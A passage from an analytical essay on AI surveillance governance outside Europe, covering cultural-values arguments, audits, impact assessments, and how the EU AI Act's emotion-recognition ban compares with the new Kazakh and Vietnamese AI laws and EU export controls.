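Confucian ethics shows how hard it is to derive a policy from a tradition. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2021) compares Chinese and European AI guidelines and links the Chinese emphasis on harmony, tolerance and shared responsibility to Confucianism. A police chief could cite harmony to justify watching a crowd. But an essay in The Next Web (2020) uses Confucian ideas of self-improvement to criticise mass surveillance, and argues that defenders of the surveillance state often misuse these ideas. *The Confucian Counsellor* contrasts Confucianism with what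 it calls "new Legalist" trends, after an ancient Chinese school that relied on strict laws and punishments. A government can't settle the matter by saying that its country is Confucian, because Confucian ideas can be used both for and against surveillance.

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, doubts that Ubuntu can be as useful for AI ethics as its supporters want. Descriptions of it list ideals such as solidarity, hospitality and consensus, from which a developer can't work out what to build. It is also mainly a southern African idea, and even South Africa left it out of its current constitution after mentioning it in the interim one. Yilma also read the national AI strategies of Benin, Egypt, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, the only African ones published in English at the time. Only Benin's contained anything resembling Ubuntu, and it didn't use the word. Egypt promotes its AI charter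 as the first in the Arab world or Africa to adhere to the principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries.

This is good evidence of what ministries write, but weaker evidence of what people believe. Ministries often copy from each other or from international bodies. Smart Africa, for example, co-wrote Ghana's strategy, and its own AI blueprint didn't address ethics at all. Like Ubuntu, "dignity", a favourite term in European documents, can be vague. Coeckelbergh (2025) cites critics who point out that people have used it both to defend and to oppose care robots for the elderly.

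### Culture as an excuse

A government that wants to watch its critics can defend doing so by arguing that cultures have different values. *Cultural Differences as Excuses?* (Wong, 2020) describes two ways to misuse this argument. An official can claim that the local culture doesn't value privacy, or that it values something else more, such as a strong state.

Early drafts of the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty, included a right to privacy, but government negotiators removed it, citing communitarian values (Mutuma, 2025, *Protecting human rights amid the rise of artificial intelligence surveillance in Africa*). Yet almost half of African states recognise the right in their own constitutions, so the negotiators were not expressing a view that all African governments share.

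Culture can also be a lazy explanation. Hagerty and Rubinov (2019), in *Global AI Ethics*, describe how Venezuelan officials blamed "indigenous culture" for a deadly cholera outbreak that the health ministry had failed to treat. In California, a doctor wondered which cultural beliefs kept a Mexican immigrant from bringing his HIV-positive son to the clinic regularly, but the man drove a bus and couldn't afford to miss work. Someone could make the same mistake in Kampala by attributing commuters' silence about cameras to culture when they have nowhere to complain.

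People who challenge these systems outside Europe also use the language of rights. S.Q. Masood relied on India's constitution when he sued over facial recognition, and Idec relied on Brazilian law. People who go to court probably care more about rights than their neighbours do, so they don't represent everyone. But surveys in China and elsewhere have found that support for surveillance falls when people learn about misuse, which suggests that Europeans aren't the only ones who care about it.

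A weaker version of the argument from cultural values still holds. Coeckelbergh notes that Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda, and that some cultures give individual privacy less weight. Wong recognizes that cultural values can be used as an excuse, but still thinks a human rights approach has to take them into account. Coeckelbergh discusses ethical pluralism as a middle way, in which cultures agree on shared core values through dialogue and then interpret them differently. But it is hard to decide who speaks for a culture. If Uganda's government chose the delegates, Bobi Wine's supporters would probably be left out, and the dialogue would lack public accountability, just as the camera surveillance does.

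### Thirty-six interviews about India

The best-known study behind the institutions argument is *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, a 2021 Google Research paper by Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues. It identifies five conditions that helped campaigners in the United States get facial recognition banned in some places. Researchers had spent decades learning to measure bias against the relevant groups. They could examine systems through public datasets and freedom of information laws. Companies were fairly responsive to complaints, some officials understood technology policy, and journalists reported on the effects.

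To see whether India had the same conditions, researchers interviewed 36 people, including 11 computer scientists, 9 activists and 6 specialists in law and policy. All had worked with marginalised communities or on social justice for at least ten years. The researchers held hour-long video interviews in English and sorted the transcripts into themes. They also analysed Indian news reports, policy documents and AI projects.

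The interviewees described most of these conditions as weak or missing. The state collects a great deal of data but doesn't let researchers see it. Companies sometimes acknowledged an incident only after an activist contacted their staff directly. The one journalist in the group said Indian technology reporters mostly cover business: "We don't ask tough questions of the state or tech companies." Several interviewees mentioned function creep. In one case, the stated purpose of a facial recognition tender changed from catching criminals to finding missing children, and police then used the system to arrest protesters.

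Adapting the software to India would not have helped those protesters. One facial recognition service, used by police in eight states, retrained a Western model on photographs of Indian film stars, who are mostly fair-skinned and so a poor sample of the population. But a more representative sample would have made the police better at identifying people at a demonstration. Sambasivan and colleagues warn that improving a model's fairness alone can be "window dressing" when the people it affects have little power over it.

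They also describe how cities such as Panchkula and Nagpur gave sanitation workers trackers with cameras, microphones and GPS. Many of these workers were Dalits, the people most oppressed by the caste system. Some women avoided using the toilet for fear that the camera would film them, and waited for the tracker's battery to die before going home. It would be hard to argue that they got their idea of privacy from Europe, but they had no one who could make the city take the trackers back.

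The study has limits. The interviewees spoke on behalf of marginalised people, and most had reasons to be critical. The researchers didn't conduct matching interviews in Europe or the United States, so their contrast with the West rests on other people's work. India also has more scrutiny than this account might suggest, from groups like the Internet Freedom Foundation, which helped Masood sue.

Local knowledge matters too. Western tests for bias usually check race and gender, so a system could pass them and still treat Dalits badly. To catch this, an Indian regulator would need both to know that a surname can reveal caste and to be allowed to see the system.

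### Consent and transparency

European AI ethics relies heavily on consent, transparency, impact assessment, independent audit and human oversight. Each depends on somebody outside the operator's control being able to act on the result.

Consent assumes that people are informed and free to refuse. Sambasivan and colleagues found that people in India often give their details to a data worker because they know and respect that person. Their trust doesn't extend to an AI system that someone builds from the data years later. Men also sometimes answer door-to-door surveys for the women of the household, and the survey records the answers as the women's own.

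A signature proves very little about consent when the operator designs the form, hands it out and decides what happens to people who don't sign. It can still do harm by making a program sound like something people chose, as the agreement that parents reportedly signed for the headband trial in Jinhua did.

Transparency depends on someone being able to check what the operator publishes and act on it. AI researchers often worry about "black boxes", models whose inner workings even their makers don't understand, but an outsider who can see such a model's results may still be able to infer how it behaves. One of the Indian interviewees, a technology policy researcher, described a worse problem, in which outsiders can't see the results either: "What happens when you don't have the output?"

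An operator that controls all the information about its system can choose to publish only the flattering part. Hong Kong's police report how many arrests their cameras have helped them make, but to judge the cameras, readers would also need to know how many people the police stopped by mistake. Publishing only the arrests looks like openness and makes it harder to complain about secrecy.

### Impact assessments

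An impact assessment sets out whom a system might harm and how to prevent that harm. It depends on an assessor who works before the purchase, hears from the people affected and can recommend against the system to somebody who might listen. Racine notes in *Reparative Algorithmic Impact Assessments* that experts don't yet agree on what an assessment should contain, and that marginalised people have routinely been left out. Operators can consult a few prestigious experts instead of the people affected.

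Racine's alternative would begin with research into past harms, pay participants for their time, and let communities control their data. The worked example is a hypothetical mental health chatbot from an American company, used in rural India. That company has reasons to cooperate because people can stop using its chatbot, whereas a police force gains nothing by paying residents to criticise its cameras.

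If the ministry buying the cameras also hires the assessor, the assessor has an incentive to recommend a few safeguards and let the project go ahead. The ministry can then tell parliament that experts have assessed the risks. If the African governments that installed cameras without an assessment start to commission assessments, the best sign of progress will be one that stops a project. Assessments are also harder to skip when a court requires them, as in Buenos Aires.

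### Audits that nobody reads

An independent audit tests how a system behaves. The auditor needs skill, money, access to the system and the freedom to publish. In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and Magaard searched for published audits and assessments of AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia for *Open Veins of AI Auditing*. They found fewer than 20 in ten years, and only 10 to 15 by the strictest definition. They found no full audit of a working system in sub-Saharan Africa, Southeast Asia or the Caribbean. By comparison, researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

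In 2019 and 2020, the organisation Eticas audited a Latin American government's system for identifying children at risk, which covered 3.9 million children and used 280 variables. The audit was never published. The government described the system's output as a child's vulnerability, but the model predicted whether the authorities would separate the child from their family. The developers chose that target because it was the easiest to predict, although many mistreated children never enter a separation programme.

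The developers reported a score of 0.94, where 1 is perfect. This measures how well the model ranks children by risk across every possible threshold. At the threshold that actually triggered alerts, the model caught only 73% of the children who were later separated. Separation is also rare, affecting about 3 children in 1,000, while the system flags the 5% with the highest scores. In a district of 100,000 children with those rates, the numbers would be:

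| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

About 96% of the flagged children would never be separated, and the model would not flag 81 of the 300 who were. A caseworker told only that the model scored 0.94 would not know either figure. The model also gave monthly scores to 16- and 17-year-olds, though its training data included nobody that age.

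Eticas delivered the report in March 2020, but the institutions that commissioned it never released it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone acted on its recommendations, and they still can't name the country. By contrast, the Inter-American Development Bank published Eticas's audit of Robot Laura, a system that warns Brazilian hospitals when a patient may be deteriorating, so hospitals could learn that the system tends to underestimate the danger to younger women.

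An unpublished audit may be worse than none, since the government can truthfully say that independent experts have examined the system. Certificates can also mislead. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, covers an organisation's procedures and paperwork, so a police force could be certified without anyone testing its cameras.

Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in Telangana that links people's records across government databases and affects their access to welfare, but didn't get access to the system. In Buenos Aires, a court ordered technical examinations of the police facial recognition network. The examinations showed that the city had run searches on more than 15,000 people who were not on the fugitive list.

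Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that audits are scarce because nobody has to pay for them, not because people lack the skill to do them. They want development banks and foundations to make independent evaluation a condition of funding and to secure, before the results are known, the right to publish them. They have an interest in this, since Eticas sells audits and Galdon Clavell is president of an auditors' association. The idea is still sensible for health and welfare systems, which these funders often support. It would do less for street cameras, which Chinese state banks often finance to sell Chinese equipment.

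### The human who checks the machine

Human oversight works only if the person checking the software has enough time and information to disagree with it, and won't be punished for doing so. The people affected also need to be able to reach a person. Sambasivan and colleagues heard that AI systems had removed the local officials and front-line workers who used to sort out problems for poor Indians. When a central server stops someone's welfare payment, one interviewee said, people "don't know who to go to to fix the problem".

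Mutuma's test for bodies that authorise the interception of communications also works for cameras. The body must be separate from the agency that does the surveillance, understand the subject, have enough resources and be qualified to judge whether the surveillance is legal. The Hong Kong police inspector who approves facial recognition searches fails the first requirement. Mutuma accepts that a minister can authorise surveillance as effectively as a court if there are enough safeguards, but this seems too generous where the minister also runs the police.

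Oversight by a subordinate lends false legitimacy by giving the operator someone to blame. If the hospital cleaner complains about her hour with the police, headquarters can reply that the software only made a suggestion and a trained officer made the decision.

A weak safeguard is still sometimes better than nothing, because it leaves records, like the search logs in the Florida number-plate cases. A future court could use even a bad impact assessment to show what a ministry knew. This depends on outsiders eventually getting the documents. If an operator can keep them secret indefinitely, the safeguard makes it look respectable without the risk that the records will be used against it.

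### Europe's own record

The argument about institutions can make Europe and the United States sound better than they are. The European Union funded iBorderCtrl, a lie detector for travellers, then fought to keep much of the project's ethical assessment secret. Galdon Clavell's earlier study of two decades of EU research funding found that fewer than a third of AI-related calls for proposals mentioned trustworthiness, privacy or ethics. In New York, a 2021 law requires employers to audit their hiring algorithms for bias every year, but fewer than 5% of the employers it covers have published an audit.

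Strong courts don't always protect people from surveillance either. Mutuma cites an account of American surveillance after the 11 September 2001 attacks, in which the government frequently broke the law, Congress did little about it and courts dismissed serious challenges on technical grounds. Mutuma concludes that even established democracies regularly fail to protect people's rights when they set up surveillance programmes.

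This is a strong objection to dividing Europe neatly from everywhere else, but it supports the main point of the institutions argument. The tools fail in Brussels and New York much as they do in Hyderabad, because the operator controls the information or nobody enforces the rule. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe the difference between richer and poorer regions as one of degree. In Europe, Patrick Breyer could at least sue and get some of the documents. These failures also mean that a government outside Europe shouldn't assume a tool works because Europeans use it.

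### What could work without a trustworthy reviewer?

If the reviewer is the weak point, rules that need less reviewing should work better, and the simplest is a ban. Any operator that uses emotion detection would break the law, so nobody would have to decide whether it is accurate enough or whether its benefits outweigh its harms. But emotion detection can run on an ordinary camera, so finding it would require an inspector who can examine the software or an employee willing to report it. If the police use it, enforcement would also require a prosecutor willing to charge them. A ban is therefore likely to work better against shops than against the state, which can exempt itself.

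Limits on collecting data depend less on the operator's later good behaviour than limits on using it do. Mutuma cites the programmer Richard Stallman's proposal to design systems that don't keep identifying data for long, rather than relying only on laws about who may look at it. If a new government repealed those laws, it still couldn't search footage that had been deleted. Detectives might lose evidence, since a recording could be gone before they knew they needed it. An engineer from outside the police would have to check the system when it is installed and after every software update. Cruder limits, such as a cap on the number of cameras, are easier to enforce because residents can count the cameras in a square themselves, though they can't tell by looking what software the cameras use.

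An advantage of regional human rights law is that the judges don't work for the operator. In Africa, this law would first need a clearer right to privacy. Mutuma lists three ways to get one: a new protocol to the African Charter, an amendment, or a broader interpretation of the rights already in it. Interpretation looks the most practical because it doesn't require the agreement of governments that bought surveillance cameras. Enforcement is the larger problem. Many African states don't submit the reports they owe under the Charter, and Russia has shown that a government can ignore a regional court. A ruling would help most in countries like Kenya, where judges have already stopped a government project and could cite the ruling.

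The fourth possibility is to give affected groups a veto, which the values argument supports. If data about one person exposes others, it makes sense for them to decide together. Sambasivan and colleagues suggest collective consent and data trusts, in which a body acting for a community decides who may use its data. To enforce a veto, a community would have to control something the operator needs, such as the data, the money or permission to put up the poles. Police who store the footage on their own servers and have a foreign loan need none of these from the residents.

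It is also hard to decide who should hold the veto. Interviewees in India worried that middle-class users of safety apps tended to mark Dalit and Muslim districts as unsafe, which could bring more police patrols to those districts. If the whole city voted, the majority might approve cameras there. The veto would protect people better if the residents being filmed held it, although a criminal gang might then pressure its neighbours to use it. A secret ballot would help, if someone independent of both the police and the gang could run it.

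Campaigners can't fill all these gaps themselves. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) finds that civil society often becomes essential where governments don't carry out their own rules, but it needs access to information and can't replace state accountability. India's home-grown public hearings, called *jan sunwai*, show what this access can achieve. Villagers check official documents to see whether money for public programmes has gone missing, which they can do because they know who lives in the village and what got built. A hearing on a police watchlist would be harder, since reading out the names would warn real suspects. But the police could tell residents how many people were on the list, for what kinds of offence, and how many of the people they stopped had been misidentified.

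## What do the European Union's AI rules achieve outside the Union?

Since February 2025, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some uses of emotion detection. A ban needs less reviewing than an audit. Union rules often spread to other countries, which legal scholars call the Brussels effect. A foreign company may change its product so that it can sell in Europe, or another government may copy the rule into its own law, which is called a legal transplant. In either case, the benefit to people outside Europe depends first on what the ban covers.

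### A smile is not an emotion

Article 5(1)(f) of the AI Act bans companies and public bodies from selling or using AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission, the Union's executive, did not include this ban in its 2021 proposal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

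The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how to read the article, although only the Union's Court of Justice can settle what it means. The ban covers only emotions inferred from biometric data, which includes face, voice, gait and typing rhythm, so it doesn't apply to software that judges mood from the words of a text. The guidelines also allow a system to detect an expression but not to infer an emotion from it, so it may record that an employee is smiling but not conclude that she is happy. Fatigue and pain count as physical states rather than emotions, so an employer may use a system that warns a drowsy driver.

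These distinctions can have odd results. Canon's office door, which opened only for people who smiled, would probably fall outside the ban because it detected smiles without inferring emotions. A call centre could not legally infer an agent's mood from her voice, but it could still search transcripts of her calls and mark her down for using too few cheerful words.

In other ways the ban is strict. It has no exception for consent, so an employer can't avoid it by adding a clause to the contract. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, it also protects people applying for a job or a place at a school. The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. The medical exception covers certified medical devices, but not general monitoring for stress or burnout. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, so an employer can't use it to look for thieves.

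It is less clear whether an employer may use AI to detect staff intentions, such as plans to resign. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring "emotions or intentions", but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum suspects that the ban therefore doesn't cover intentions. The Dutch data protection authority thinks it does, and the Commission takes the same view in its guidelines, which don't define an intention.

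### Why the police may still use it

The AI Act's preamble justifies the ban mainly on the grounds that the science is doubtful and that workers and students have little power over those who monitor them. Both reasons apply at least as strongly to a suspect in an interrogation room, who may not be free to leave. Yet the ban covers only workplaces and educational institutions. Everywhere else, including police stations and borders, the Act classes emotion detection as "high-risk", which means it is legal under certain conditions. This class includes systems that read shoppers' faces, and would include São Paulo's advertising screens if they were used in the EU. The Act does not apply to systems used only for defence or national security.

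Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage the risks, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the delay covers biometrics, migration, employment and education. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision.

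If a border force installed a successor to the lie detector iBorderCtrl today, the high-risk duties would therefore not yet apply, although data protection law would. The same amendment added bans on AI that produces child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. Legislators did not mention emotion detection in their stated reasons for adding these bans.

European regulators could act against emotion detection even before the ban. In 2022 Hungary's data protection authority, relying only on general privacy law, found that Budapest Bank had acted illegally by using AI to analyse the emotions of customers and employees, and ordered it to stop analysing emotions in their voices. A government that copies the text of Article 5 doesn't automatically get a regulator with the power to investigate companies and give them orders, as Hungary's has.

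### One product, two settings

The amended AI Act applies to companies that sell AI in the Union, wherever they are based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Emotion detection is usually one feature of a larger program, and a foreign supplier can switch it off for customers in Europe and leave it on for those in Manila. A supplier might in theory remove it from all its products to sell the same version everywhere, but that makes more sense when separate versions are expensive, as they can be for cars or chemicals.

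Another clause in the Act could help some workers abroad. It covers operators outside the Union when someone uses their system's output inside it. Suppose a German client receives emotion scores for call-centre agents in the Philippines and uses them to demand that the lowest-scoring agents be replaced. That would be use inside the Union, so the ban might protect the agents. But they would have to find out about the scores, and a European authority would have to take up their case.

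### Kazakhstan's wider ban

The Republic of Kazakhstan's AI law, *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025), took effect on 18 January 2026. According to Khamidullina, it is the first dedicated AI law in the Eurasian Economic Union, a trade bloc that includes Russia. Several of the law's bans resemble those in Article 5, including those on manipulating people and exploiting the vulnerable. It also bans systems that determine a person's emotions without consent, "except in cases provided for by the laws".

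This ban is wider than the European one because it applies everywhere and is not expressly limited to biometric data. If a station camera in Astana labelled the hospital cleaner "agitated", the system would be illegal unless she had agreed to it or another law allowed it, whereas the European ban would not cover her at a station.

But the two exceptions could remove most of the protection. An employer can ask staff to sign a consent form. Parliament can also pass an ordinary law authorising the police to detect emotions. That would at least be more open than a secret contract, since people could read the law and object.

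Kazakhstan's list of bans also leaves out live facial recognition. In the European Union, police may use it in public only for specific purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, and normally need prior approval from a court or an independent authority. A government can copy only the parts of Article 5 that restrict its police least.

A central government body enforces the AI law, and it also makes AI policy and writes the regulations. Owners classify the risk of their own systems. Auditors must look for banned functions such as emotion detection. But the law requires an audit only when an owner applies to join an official list of "trusted" high-risk systems, and a company secretly reading emotions would have no reason to apply.

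According to Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan Introduces Fines for Misuse of Artificial Intelligence*, Kazakhstan's new fines are mainly for failing to disclose AI-generated content and for causing harm with AI. Detecting emotions without consent is not listed as a separate offence, so an authority might first have to prove harm.

The law's definition of a "user" is another problem for people seeking a remedy. Users can ask for an explanation of results that affect their rights, and they can refuse to deal with an AI system unless a law requires it. But the law defines a user as someone who uses the system to perform a task, which describes a police officer monitoring a camera better than a person being filmed. Another article mentions users "in relation to whom decisions are made", so a sympathetic court could read the word more broadly.

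### What Vietnam dropped

IAPP's *Vietnam's first standalone AI law* calls the law, in force since 1 March 2026, a "clear manifestation of the Brussels effect". The first draft was closer to the European model than the final law is. In September 2025 the government proposed banning emotion detection at work and in education, along with most live biometric identification by police in public, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and Technology opened consultation on Draft Law*. The draft that the science minister presented on 21 November still had a category of "unacceptable" risk, according to VietNamNet's *AI law draft sets out strict penalties and fake content warnings*.

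The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December without that category. Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law* (2026) notes that the law lists prohibited acts instead. Those listed in the National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) include large-scale deception and fake content that endangers public order, but not emotion detection or live facial recognition. Vietnam kept the European approach of sorting systems by risk but dropped the bans that would have restricted its police most. It isn't clear who had them removed, or why.

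In June 2026 Vietnam's government listed the systems it considers high-risk. Rahmat Lim's *Vietnam identifies high-risk AI systems across six sectors* (2026) counts 46 of them, including 31 in transport and 3 in education. Policing is not one of the six sectors. The Prime Minister of Vietnam's *Decision 33/2026/QD-TTg List of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) includes systems that monitor pupils using facial recognition, eye tracking or emotional data. Schools in Vietnam can use AI to infer pupils' emotions from their faces, which schools in the European Union can't do, and the supplier may carry out the required assessment itself.

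Vietnam's list also covers software that infers people's ethnicity or religion so that officials can take administrative measures against them. A registered assessment body must certify such software before anyone uses it. The AI Act bans systems that infer a person's race or religious beliefs from biometric data, so Vietnam can approve software that the EU would in many cases forbid.

Live facial recognition at transport hubs is on the high-risk list only if its results lead directly to enforcement and no officer independently verifies them. Software that looks for suspicious behaviour at airport security is on the list only if it can trigger an alert or intervention before security staff confirm its findings. An operator can therefore take either system off the list by having staff verify its results first.

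This affects what compensation people can claim. In Vietnam, the operator of a high-risk system generally has to compensate people the system harms, even if the operator followed every rule. If the cleaner were stopped at a station in Hanoi after an officer had confirmed a false match, the system would probably not be high-risk, so she would not have that automatic claim.

### Three laws side by side

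| | European Union | Kazakhstan | Vietnam |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ban on emotion detection | At work and in education, even with consent | Everywhere, unless the person consents | None; high-risk in schools |
| Exemptions for the state | Police and border use is high-risk, not banned; national security is outside the Act | Any use that a law allows | Activities exclusively for defence or security are outside the law |
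| Enforcing body | National authorities that must act independently | A central government body that also makes AI policy | Ministry of Science and Technology, which also leads AI policy |
| Route to a remedy | Complaint to the national authority, or court | Explanations for "users"; damages under the Civil Code | Complaint to the government; automatic compensation for harm from high-risk systems |

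Kazakhstan's law contains the broadest ban but little about the people a system watches. Vietnam has no ban, but its law defines an "affected person" as anyone whose rights or interests an AI system affects, directly or indirectly. Operators of high-risk systems must give affected people general information about how the system works. The cleaner could learn that a camera compares faces with a watchlist, but probably not her own score.

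Vietnam's deadlines also come before Europe's. High-risk systems that were already running must comply by 1 March 2027, or by 1 September 2027 in education, health care and finance. The equivalent European duties start in December 2027.

### Nine thousand cameras in Hanoi

The new law has not slowed the spread of AI cameras in Hanoi, Vietnam's capital. *Hanoi police to deploy 2,460 AI cameras to boost security* (Minh Duy and Hong Quang, 2026) reported that the police launched the first phase of their network in December 2025 with 1,837 AI cameras, and that a second phase would bring the city's total to nearly 5,000 in July 2026. *Hanoi eyes use of 9,000 AI cameras to monitor flooding* (Tuoi Tre News, 2026) reported more than 9,000 in the city by 1 December, although the two totals may not count the same cameras.

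Most of the cameras added in July monitor traffic. But VietnamPlus' *AI-powered cameras poised to replace police on streets by Dec.18* reports that the police also use AI cameras to recognise wanted people and alert a command centre. SGGP's *AI cameras strengthen security and urban order in Ho Chi Minh City* reports that cameras in various parts of Vietnam analyse behaviour and detect "suspicious individuals". That comes close to inferring intentions, which would count as emotion recognition in Europe if the software used biometric data.

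The cameras may well prevent some violence. In June 2026, police in Phú Thọ province used facial recognition to find 18 teenagers allegedly preparing for a fight and detained them within 30 minutes, according to the OECD's *AI Surveillance Cameras Prevent Youth Gang Violence in Phú Thọ* (2026).

DTiNews' *Hanoi to install more than 20,000 AI cameras across inner city* (2026) describes a much larger, police-led plan to install 21,671 more AI cameras, most of them along 993 inner-city streets. The authorities approved the plan under an emergency order in April, a month after the AI law took effect.

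The police might argue that the law doesn't apply, because it excludes AI used "exclusively" for defence or security. But many of the cameras already catch traffic offences, and the city also wants to use them to monitor floods, which is not a security purpose. In this case, function creep could help the public by bringing a police network under the AI law. The police could reply that searching for faces is a separate activity, even when the same cameras have other uses.

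If the law does apply, public bodies must write and publish an impact report on any system that significantly affects human rights, even if it is not on the high-risk list. They can leave out state secrets, trade secrets and personal data. If the police had to disclose who was on the watchlist for the 21,671 cameras and how often the software was wrong, that would be a real achievement for a transplanted law. But they could also use the secrecy exceptions to withhold almost everything.

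### Who can use a copied law?

Supporters of legal transplants argue that even a weak law gives people something to cite. Brazil is good evidence for this. Its data protection law borrows heavily from the Union's, and the judge in São Paulo relied on the Brazilian law's consent requirement when she ruled against ViaQuatro's emotion-reading screens. But a consumer group brought that case, and neither the Kazakh nor the Vietnamese AI law gives associations a right to sue on the public's behalf.

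A law copied from the Union's rules could still help against private companies, as China's privacy law has. A Kazakh call-centre agent who never signed a consent form can now tell her employer that scoring her mood is illegal, which was harder to do before. An official worried about a police project can also cite the law inside the government, where an argument about European values might not persuade colleagues.

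Critics answer that a copied law can make an operator look accountable when it isn't. Kazakhstan's government can tell foreign investors that it bans emotion detection without consent, while keeping the power to exempt itself. Vietnamese police can say that their facial recognition complies with a modern AI law because an officer checks each match. Such claims are hard to challenge when the body that supervises AI also promotes it, because disproving them would embarrass its own government.

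In both countries, the critics are more convincing about the police, and the supporters about employers and shops. No penalty for emotion detection seems to have become public in either country by early December 2026, but this assessment could change quickly because both laws are less than a year old and older systems in Vietnam still have time to comply. A published order against a ministry or police force would weaken the critics' case more than a dozen fines for unlabelled AI videos would.

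### What European companies may still sell abroad

Europe also influences surveillance elsewhere through its exports. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that studies automated decision-making, has pointed out that European companies may still export systems that the AI Act bans within the EU. The Act applies to AI that suppliers sell or put into service "in the Union". A Dutch company could therefore sell a classroom emotion detector to a school in Vietnam, even though a school in Amsterdam may not use it.

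Forbidding the export of anything banned in the Union would still allow sales of emotion detection to the most dangerous customers. The Act bans the technology only at work and in education, so the export ban would stop a sale to a school but not to a police force or prison. Legislators would need a separate rule based on who the buyer is and what it is likely to do.

In *Out of Control* (2020), Amnesty International reported that companies from France, Sweden and the Netherlands had sold surveillance technology to Chinese security bodies and institutions linked to them. The French company Morpho, now part of Idemia, won a contract in 2015 to supply facial recognition to Shanghai's police. Sweden's Axis Communications supplied cameras for Chinese public surveillance networks. The Dutch company Noldus sold its emotion-detection product, FaceReader, to Chinese customers, including universities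 with links to the police. Two of the universities that bought Noldus products were in Xinjiang.

Amnesty's evidence shows who bought the products more clearly than how they used them. A university might use FaceReader for ordinary psychology research, and Noldus denied that its software was suitable for mass surveillance. But the examples support Amnesty's main complaint that European law did not require the companies to examine the risk before selling.

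In 2021 the Union tightened its export rules for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military or security uses. The regulation lists products that companies need a licence to export. It also lets governments require a licence for unlisted "cyber-surveillance" products if the buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must tell the authorities, who then decide whether it needs a licence.

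The weak point is the definition of cyber-surveillance, which covers only products specially designed for covert surveillance using data from information or telecommunications systems. Phone-hacking software clearly fits, but a visible street camera may not. Under the Commission's 2024 guidance, facial recognition and emotion detection can qualify in some cases, for example when the software analyses stored video. That is sensible, since people who notice a camera may not know that it is being used to search for their face or judge their mood. A company that wants to avoid a licence can still argue that its product is designed for shops or traffic control.

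### When another supplier is waiting

An export limit does little for the people being watched if the buyer goes to another supplier. Suppose foreign police forces want to buy 100 emotion-detection systems in a year, 20 of them from Europe. If European governments refuse export licences for 15 of those 20, but the buyers replace 12 of them with Chinese systems, total sales fall only from 100 to 97.

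How many buyers can switch suppliers depends on the product. Chinese companies sell both emotion detection and street cameras, so a European refusal to export either would mainly keep European companies from taking part. But the major exporters of phone-hacking software are Germany, Italy and Israel, so refusing to export it could leave a police force without a good substitute, at least for a while, especially if the three governments acted together.

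Switching suppliers can also make abuses harder to uncover. Amnesty could write to Noldus, and Dutch journalists and members of parliament could ask questions about the sale. If a Chinese company took the contract, the people being watched would be no safer, and outsiders might learn less about the system. This is an argument for attaching conditions to some exports instead of refusing them all. A licence could require the buyer to keep search logs and let an independent inspector read them, and the supplier could stop sending updates if the buyer refused. But it is hard to think of a condition that would make it acceptable to sell a prison a system for reading inmates' emotions.

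Licensing can also expose sales that the buyer's government would prefer to hide. The 2021 regulation requires the Union to publish annual figures on applications to export cyber-surveillance products, including the destinations and decisions. The figures may not identify the company or the police force, but where a government keeps its surveillance contracts secret, they could give a journalist the first official evidence that someone had tried to buy such a product.
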